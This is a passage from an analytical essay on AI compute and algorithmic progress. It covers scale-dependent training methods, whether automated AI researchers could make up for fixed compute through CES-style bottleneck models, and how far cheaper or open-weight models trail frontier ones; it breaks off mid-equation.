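Catch-up estimates partly avoid this problem because they compare two models that developers actually trained. But each estimate still applies only to the level of ability at which it was measured, as with Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers.

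### How reliable the extrapolation is

None of the models in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the headline figure extends their curves about 100,000-fold, so small errors in the slopes lead to very large errors in the result. The team tested this by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When it held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and tilted the curves around that point, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When it changed only the exponent in the formula, the total ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The first test is fairer because the second also changes the losses that the team had measured.

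The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. The earlier evidence described in the MIT paper is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference between Transformers and hybrids of the two designs.

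The paper may understate how much other gains depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the largest gain the paper treats as constant, the 2x for mixture-of-experts models, probably varies. Two studies the article cites both find that this gain grows with compute, but they disagree widely about its size, with one estimating 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. Some other methods help less as compute grows. According to another paper that Forethought cites, filtering the training text helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

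A bigger gap is that the MIT study covers only pretraining methods up to 2023. Both of the large changes it identifies were available by 2022, so they can't explain why the compute needed to match models from 2023 onwards has kept falling, probably by 5x to 20x a year. Better data and post-training are more likely causes, but nobody has measured how their benefits vary with scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can strengthen what worked, and because small models stop improving at a lower level of performance. It calls this evidence suggestive and says a clean experiment would be difficult.

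### Sorting methods by whether they need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing methods into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which help a lot at high compute but help little or even hurt at low compute. They sorted seven well-known methods and estimated each method's gain, mostly from the papers that introduced them. They then tested five of the methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

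| Method | Needs scale? | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 20–50x | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | yes | 7–11x | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | yes | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | yes | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Rotary position encoding | no | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
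| Layer normalisation | no | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention | no | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Last three combined | no | not estimated | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the others. Sparse attention skips some of these comparisons. Multi-query attention stores less about each token, which makes generating text about twelve times faster but doesn't speed up training. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but saves time by moving less data.

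The experiments only weakly support the sorting. The two methods that supposedly need scale did improve with size, but the paper doesn't report a gain above 1 for either. Its table is also inconsistent, because it lists a lower loss for the larger model with each of these methods than without it, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

The methods that supposedly work equally well at any scale lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. This could be a real trend or a result of stopping early, because the experiment tested only two sizes and ended the runs after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps of full training. The MIT team found nearly equal exponents for the retro and modern Transformers, which suggests that such gains do persist as models grow, at least up to 29 million parameters.

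The published estimates are also rough. The 11x estimate for mixture of experts is the ratio of the GPU hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B to those DeepSeek used for V3, so it also reflects every other difference between the two models.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an Epoch AI essay by one of the paper's co-authors, goes further, attributing "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain to methods that need scale. Multiplying the published gains in the table gives these methods a share of 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale. That is close to the MIT figure, but both studies use the Transformer as their main example, and multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total.

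Josephson also argues that developers need a lot of compute to discover such methods, because a small test may make them look useless. He reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to show how a method scales. This makes his claim weaker but more plausible, because finding a scale-dependent method then requires only a series of such experiments, which takes much less compute than a full frontier run.

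### If compute stopped growing

If compute stopped growing, developers would keep the savings they have already achieved. Methods would probably improve more slowly than they have in the past, when training runs were growing quickly. Forethought estimates the difference using an earlier version of the MIT figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

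Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the arrival of the Transformer. The MIT paper's 2.6x for later changes is about 1.2x a year when spread over 2017 to 2023. Adding the paper's 2x for mixture of experts and 3x for better data raises this to about 1.6x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a higher figure for the core learning method, a guess of another 10x since 2018, or about 1.3x a year. All these figures leave out post-training, so they probably understate gains in overall ability.

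Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of the problem in an appendix. The usual model is C = A × T, where C now stands for capabilities, A for the efficiency of methods and T for training compute, so that better methods always help. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. If T then doubles to 200, capabilities rise to 40,000. In this model, a sudden improvement in methods has only a limited effect until compute also increases.

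Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large runs, but they explain this differently. Developers were scaling up, so they looked for methods that work at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a small run. Someone with little compute also could not have checked a method that only works in a large run. If compute stayed fixed for years, researchers would look for different methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster than the historical record suggests.

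The history of the Transformer partly supports this. Its inventors demonstrated it on translation, in runs of about 3 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so they did not choose it for its performance at 10^25 FLOP. But the field built on it during years of rapid scaling, when a design that worked only in small runs would have attracted little interest. DeepSeek is not a good test case even though it was short of advanced chips, because V3 was still a very large run and Josephson counts its most important methods among those that need scale. Nobody has observed a whole field working under a fixed limit on compute, so the reply remains untested, but it is a good reason not to treat 1.2x or 1.6x a year as an upper limit.

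Forethought adds that the estimate could also move up if each level of compute makes new methods possible. The number of methods found at earlier levels would then be weak evidence of how many remain to be found at today's level.

Scale dependence also affects proposals to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research into better methods, because it projects that the compute needed for a given ability will fall 3x a year. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, the cap would stay effective for longer than that rate implies, and there would be less need to restrict research. Scale dependence would make the *AI 2040* plan harder to carry out, because the plan has training runs growing from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while progress in methods slows.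 A scale-dependent method saves more and becomes easier to notice as runs grow, so it would be hard to keep developers from finding it.

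## Judging whether automated researchers could replace compute

If AI systems did the research, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could have far more researchers than it has today. Methods might then improve quickly enough to make up for the lack of additional compute. Past rates of progress would be a poor guide, because people did nearly all the research behind them.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for the number being ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that the AI systems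 match human experts, cost no more to run than today's and use all of OpenAI's capacity.

Automated researchers would find methods that make AI systems cheaper to run and more capable, which would enlarge the research workforce again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this loop could plausibly keep accelerating even with fixed hardware. That depends on the returns to research, r, which equals 1 if doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of methods. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows when r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, although two of the three ranges extend well below 1. Chan and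 colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The main objection is that new ideas have to be tested, and tests use compute. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He imagines a sceptic who grants that clever researchers would waste less compute, but thinks extra researchers add nothing once experiments are as efficient as they can be. Progress would then slow, the sceptic argues, because new ideas get harder to find and take more experiments. A laboratory with enough compute to test ten ideas a year gains little from having four thousand ideas instead of forty, except that it can choose the ten more carefully.

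### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which methods improve, K is the compute for experiments and L is the research labour, all set to 1 today. The share s is the weight given to compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so each is of little use without the other.

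Suppose that compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and leaves

Y = (s × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ) = s^(1/ρ)

With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6, so methods could improve at most about six times as fast as today, however many researchers there were and however brilliant they were. The table applies the formula with s = 0.5.

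| ρ | σ | Pace with 10x the researchers | Pace with 1,000x | Pace with 1,000,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.7x | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 110x | 1,000x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | none |

The value of ρ matters little for the first tenfold increase in researchers unless it is very low, but it matters more than any other factor when there are a million times as many. The ceiling also depends on compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds, which would lower the ceiling to 2.8x if ρ is −0.4 and 7.6x if ρ is −0.2.

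The formula limits the speed of progress but not the total amount. An Epoch AI essay that Davidson quotes goes further and argues that with ρ = −0.4, an acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. The speed limit alone implies only that progress would never exceed about six times today's pace and would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

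### Where the values of ρ come from

Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing in this argument because nobody had yet estimated ρ for AI research. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated σ for manufacturing at 0.7, which is ρ = −0.43 before rounding and gives a ceiling of 5x. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later version of their work with a σ range of 0.5 to 0.7, and at 0.5 the ceiling is 2x. Davidson gives a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15 across economic studies, which puts the ceiling between about 2x and 100x.

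These studies compare factories in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two. Using them to predict what a thousand or a million times as many researchers could do applies the formula far outside the range in which it has been tested. They also count workers without measuring their ability. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company rather than the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, better researchers alone could produce the maximum speed-up possible at ρ = −0.4, without any increase in their number.

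Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of code, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much by building tiny washing machines. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x doubtful. These figures are informed guesses, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

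He also thinks the formula may have the wrong form. It assumes that the scarcest input limits research progress, but there may be several ways to improve AI, such as better data or better software around a finished model, and progress needs only one that uses little compute.

The history of the field gives a stronger reason to doubt low values of ρ. The formula treats compute and researchers symmetrically, so adding compute with a fixed staff should hit a ceiling too. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude more than the number of researchers. One commenter on the note pointed out that a value like −0.4 implies compute should by now be nearly worthless to researchers, and companies should spend a falling share of their budgets on it. Companies are instead spending a rising share. Davidson accepted this as a further reason to put ρ above −0.2, and his range is −0.2 to 0.

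### If only large experiments count

The sceptic can reply that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because small ones don't show what works at scale. Suppose a laboratory has 300 units of research compute and its largest run takes 100, so it can run three experiments of that size. If the largest run grows to 1,000 units and research compute to 3,000, it can still run only three. On this view, compute never became plentiful, so the historical record doesn't count against a low ρ.

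Better methods don't obviously help either. If efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run six experiments that match the old frontier. But its largest run also becomes twice as effective, so it can still run only three experiments at the new frontier.

Davidson replies, much as he did to Josephson, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that methods have kept improving. He adds that methods improved even as the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

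A thought experiment from the comments is harder for the sceptic to answer. Imagine a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If OpenAI is already near the point where extra labour stops helping, this company should be so short of labour that extra compute is almost useless. Yet it could surely use more chips to search automatically through many designs or to run every test at a larger size. Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not decisive.

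Even without a ceiling, compute can stop the loop from accelerating. If ρ = 0 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises effective research input by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. Ho and Whitfill conclude that every estimate of r should therefore be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop fades. Davidson, by contrast, considers returns comfortably high enough for the loop to accelerate when ρ = 0. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models to be useful. If they do, the sceptical conclusion is probably right. But if better methods allow more useful experiments with the same compute, both inputs grow together and there is no reason to divide by three.

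Overall, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Even if a lack of compute did not prevent this, the time needed for training runs and experiments could. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many excellent researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

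### An estimate from AI companies' own data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly. They collected headcounts, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should shift strongly towards compute. σ is the slope of the relationship between the logarithm of the compute-to-staff ratio and the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices.

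When the input is measured as raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute is 2.58. This means that they are good substitutes, and that there is no ceiling on the progress that adding researchers could produce with fixed compute. When the input is measured as near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

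The data are too limited to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate for the same year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute. The fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, even though the second model is supposed to estimate the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong for this reason.

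The first result is fragile too. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes this as qualitatively similar, but a ceiling exists only when σ is below 1. With equal shares, the ceiling would be about 300x, too high to matter for a long time.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to estimate when that compute would limit progress. To get better estimates, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

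### How much compute past discoveries took

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used to develop the methods that frontier models rely on. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

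The amount of compute used varies widely. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. A 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once used almost 10,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. But several of these nine needed a lot of hardware for short tests because they divide work among many chips.

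Without those nine, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1x a year. Both grew faster than computing performance per dollar, which improved 1.3x a year, so researchers were not just taking advantage of cheaper chips. However, frontier training runs grew about 5x a year over much of this period. Experiments that introduced new methods therefore became smaller relative to the frontier, which supports Davidson over the sceptic.

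Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap on hardware equal to eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rival states' research into methods.

Barnett's table also suggests that doing without large amounts of compute is getting harder. Exactly half of the innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, but only three of the 14 from 2023 or 2024 did. All three are ways of spreading work across chips, and two of them used far more hardware than eight H100s. About a third of the whole list falls within both limits, 10^21 FLOP and eight H100s. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical innovation with significant compute needs will take 10^24 FLOP, so a cap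 that would have restricted little in 2020 could restrict much more by then.

The count leaves out failed experiments, methods that companies keep secret and everything that happens after pretraining. It also omits most later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models, which is where the sceptic expects the compute to go. On the other hand, it may overstate how much compute the research needed, because researchers had plenty and might have managed with much less. Barnett's caps also apply to each project, whereas automated researchers on fixed hardware would have to share one total among a growing number of projects. His results show that many useful ideas took little compute to test, but not how much faster ideas would arrive if the number of researchers were unlimited.

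### Whether automation has sped up research so far

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the Rosetta Stone scale. They assume that 1% more research effort makes methods 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both grown about 3x a year. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

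Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

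This margin is uncertain. If methods improve 10x a year once post-training is included, as Epoch AI later estimated, the return on research effort doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough if the engineers' answers were accurate, but they probably aren't. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Speeding up human tasks also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because labour is only one input. So the loop is probably not sustaining itself yet, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

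Fast progress could also end early. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that part's compute use to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster. If that code already uses half of the hardware's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

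The developers' own figures show rapid automation, but they mostly measure activity. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second figure. Its engineers also merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

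Comparing research decisions comes closer to measuring judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. None of these results shows whether the compute needed for a given ability is falling faster than before.

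OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds these systems' work valuable. But automated researchers run on chips too, so if the amount of hardware is fixed, running more of them leaves less compute for testing ideas.

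## Measuring what extra compute still buys at the frontier

Scaling laws imply diminishing returns to compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the well-known graphs by Kaplan and colleagues make this hard to see because both axes are logarithmic and cropped. On ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply and then flattens. If the leading developers are already on the flat part of the curve, their next large training run will gain them little, and a competitor with a small budget gives up little by not scaling up.

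### When the leader's advantage peaks

Gundlach and colleagues used this flattening to predict that cheap models will catch up. They compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000 on every run, while the leader raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

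The table puts these figures into their formula for the loss, L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7.

| Year | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Meek developer's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 13x | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | 70x | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580x | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000x | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

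The gap peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed, which happens at

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln g_i)

Here g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly factors for hardware, methods and investment, and α is the exponent in the loss formula. The two inner logarithms are ln 14 = 2.64 and ln 3.92 = 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, whose logarithm is 0.66. The denominator is 0.155 × 1.27 = 0.197, so the leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years. It then shrinks even though the leader's spending keeps multiplying. If the leader stopped raising its spending after year 5, its advantage in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09, so five more years of exponential spending growth add only 0.03.

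In the formula, the time until the leaders' advantage peaks does not depend on the starting budget. That time is counted from when the budget was enough to train the best model in the world. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over a developer with that budget should have peaked around 2022.

The exponent matters much more than the other inputs. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.057, the same formula puts the peak after 9.1 years, which Gundlach and colleagues round to ten. The growth rate of investment hardly changes the timing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and either rate puts the peak after 3.3 to 3.5 years. If methods improved 10x a year for everybody, as some catch-up estimates suggest, the peak would come after two years.

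It is less clear how much a gap of 0.20 or 0.09 matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years. Thirty tokens is about one sentence, so by this test the models are still easy to tell apart at that point. Models with a small difference in average loss can also differ by a whole skill. For example, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

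Gundlach and colleagues' own data give the prediction mixed support. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, the best has come remarkably close to the best model at any price. But this comparison groups models by the cost of running them, not training them. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

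### Measures with and without a ceiling

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revised the argument with two colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They show that convergence depends on how one measures ability. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure that improves with compute and has a limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the same limit. Examples are the loss, which can't fall below its floor, and any test scored from 0% to 100%.

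On a measure without a ceiling, the gap between the leader and the meek developer keeps widening if the measure grows faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (log log C), and disappears if it grows more slowly. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's 4-fold. The logarithm of each then grows in a straight line, and the leader's line is about 1.9 times as steep, so in the long run the logarithm of the leader's compute is about 1.9 times that of the meek developer's. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap on a measure that grows like log log C settles at a fixed size.

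Hardly any useful measure grows as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. At that rate, going from 10^2 to 10^20 FLOP adds as much as going from 10^20 to 10^200. In practice, then, how much extra compute still improves a measure at the frontier nearly always depends on whether that measure has a ceiling.

### One ability measured two ways

Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps. It then completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Each time the error rate halves, the success rate on short tasks rises by less, but the length of task the model can complete half the time roughly doubles. With an error rate of 1%, the model completes 90% of ten-step tasks and half of 69-step tasks. At 0.5%, it completes 95% of ten-step tasks and half of 138-step tasks. At 0.25%, it completes 97.5% of ten-step tasks and half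 of 277-step tasks.

Each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If a model's loss above the floor is L, it gives the right token a probability of about e^−L and gets T tokens in a row right with probability e^−LT. When errors are rare, this is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate is about LT, and halving it for a given T requires halving L. L is proportional to C^−0.155, where C is compute, so halving L takes 2^(1/0.155) times as much compute. With the older exponent of 0.057, the factor would be about 190,000.

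Fogelson and colleagues also model a version based on METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of attempts. In their scenario, both developers match GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon then doubles every seven months, while the meek developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The table uses their constants.

| Start of | Leader's horizon | Meek developer's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Meek developer's success on one-hour tasks |
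|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes | 46% | 27% |
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 320 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |
| 2035 | 120,000 hours | 220 hours | nearly 100% | 99% |

Fogelson and colleagues call this a stylised estimate, not a forecast. The same trend can support opposite conclusions, depending on the measure. On one-hour tasks, the gap between the leader and the meek developer peaks at about 33 percentage points around 2027 and almost disappears by 2035. Over the same ten years, the leader's horizon grows from less than three times the meek developer's to more than 500 times.

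The right measure depends on what people want from the model. A programmer who checks an AI system's work every few hours only needs it to be reliable for that long, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough, but one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the best. The same is already true in chess. The strongest engines still improve with more computing power, but an engine on any budget smartphone can beat the world champion, so the extra strength is only useful against other engines, where even a tiny advantage can win a winner-take-all contest.

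Some dangerous abilities probably have a ceiling in this sense. If most of the harm comes from a model being able to guide a novice through making a weapon at all, a model that does it better adds little danger. Restricting a rival's chips would then delay such an ability without preventing it. Other dangers, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how well it adapts to active defenders, may have no ceiling.

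Convergence also depends on better methods reaching the meek developer. If leading companies keep more of their methods secret, convergence will take longer, perhaps so long that it no longer matters for today's decisions.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most common way to measure how quickly others catch up is to compare the best closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. Since January 2026, the lag has averaged four months and 8 points. It seems to be longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly.

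Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can make it look smaller than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open-weight GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model that scored the same 51 only 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Epoch AI's figures show the same pattern. At the frontier's average pace of 14 index points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, not four.

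These lags are weaker evidence that compute is losing importance than is sometimes claimed, because most open-weight developers near the frontier are not meek in Gundlach and colleagues' sense. A developer moving at 55% of the leader's speed would fall another five months behind every year. If it had started level with GPT-4, it would have been more than a year behind by 2026. Open-weight developers have stayed much closer by increasing their own compute, distilling the leaders' models, or both. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and is by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's own published results, it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks.

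Such models may still be good enough for much of the market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. Customers may not need more than a certain level of ability for these tasks, and a developer with a large but not record-breaking budget may be able to reach it.

### What ten times the compute adds

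Ho and colleagues' scale of ability rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, so it is a mighty measure by Fogelson and colleagues' criterion. The scale's abstract points are hard to interpret, but Ho and colleagues found that the scale predicts METR's time horizon, accounting for 85% of the variation in the horizon's logarithm (R² = 0.85). Each additional point corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long (e^3.69).

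Combining this with their estimate that each unit of ln F adds 0.168 units lets us estimate the effect of a larger training run. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, which makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long. Doubling the compute makes it about 1.5 times as long. These returns are large, but the estimate is based on twelve LLaMA models and varies between families. For a tenfold increase in compute, the LLaMA 2 family alone implies a horizon 6.2 times as long, and the newer LLaMA 3.1 family only 2.3 times.

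All three figures are well above what the loss curve suggests. In the model with independent steps, ten times the compute cuts the error rate by a factor of 10^0.155, which makes the horizon only 1.4 times as long. Either real tasks don't behave like chains of independent steps, or the average loss on ordinary text understates how much compute improves the abilities that long tasks need. This is one reason not to conclude from the flattening loss that large training runs have stopped being useful.

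The scale also gives a rough estimate of compute's share of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 5x a year, that growth contributed 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year, or about half of the improvement. The rest came from better methods and data.

### Separating compute from developers' own methods

A different study gives compute a much larger share. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

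ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

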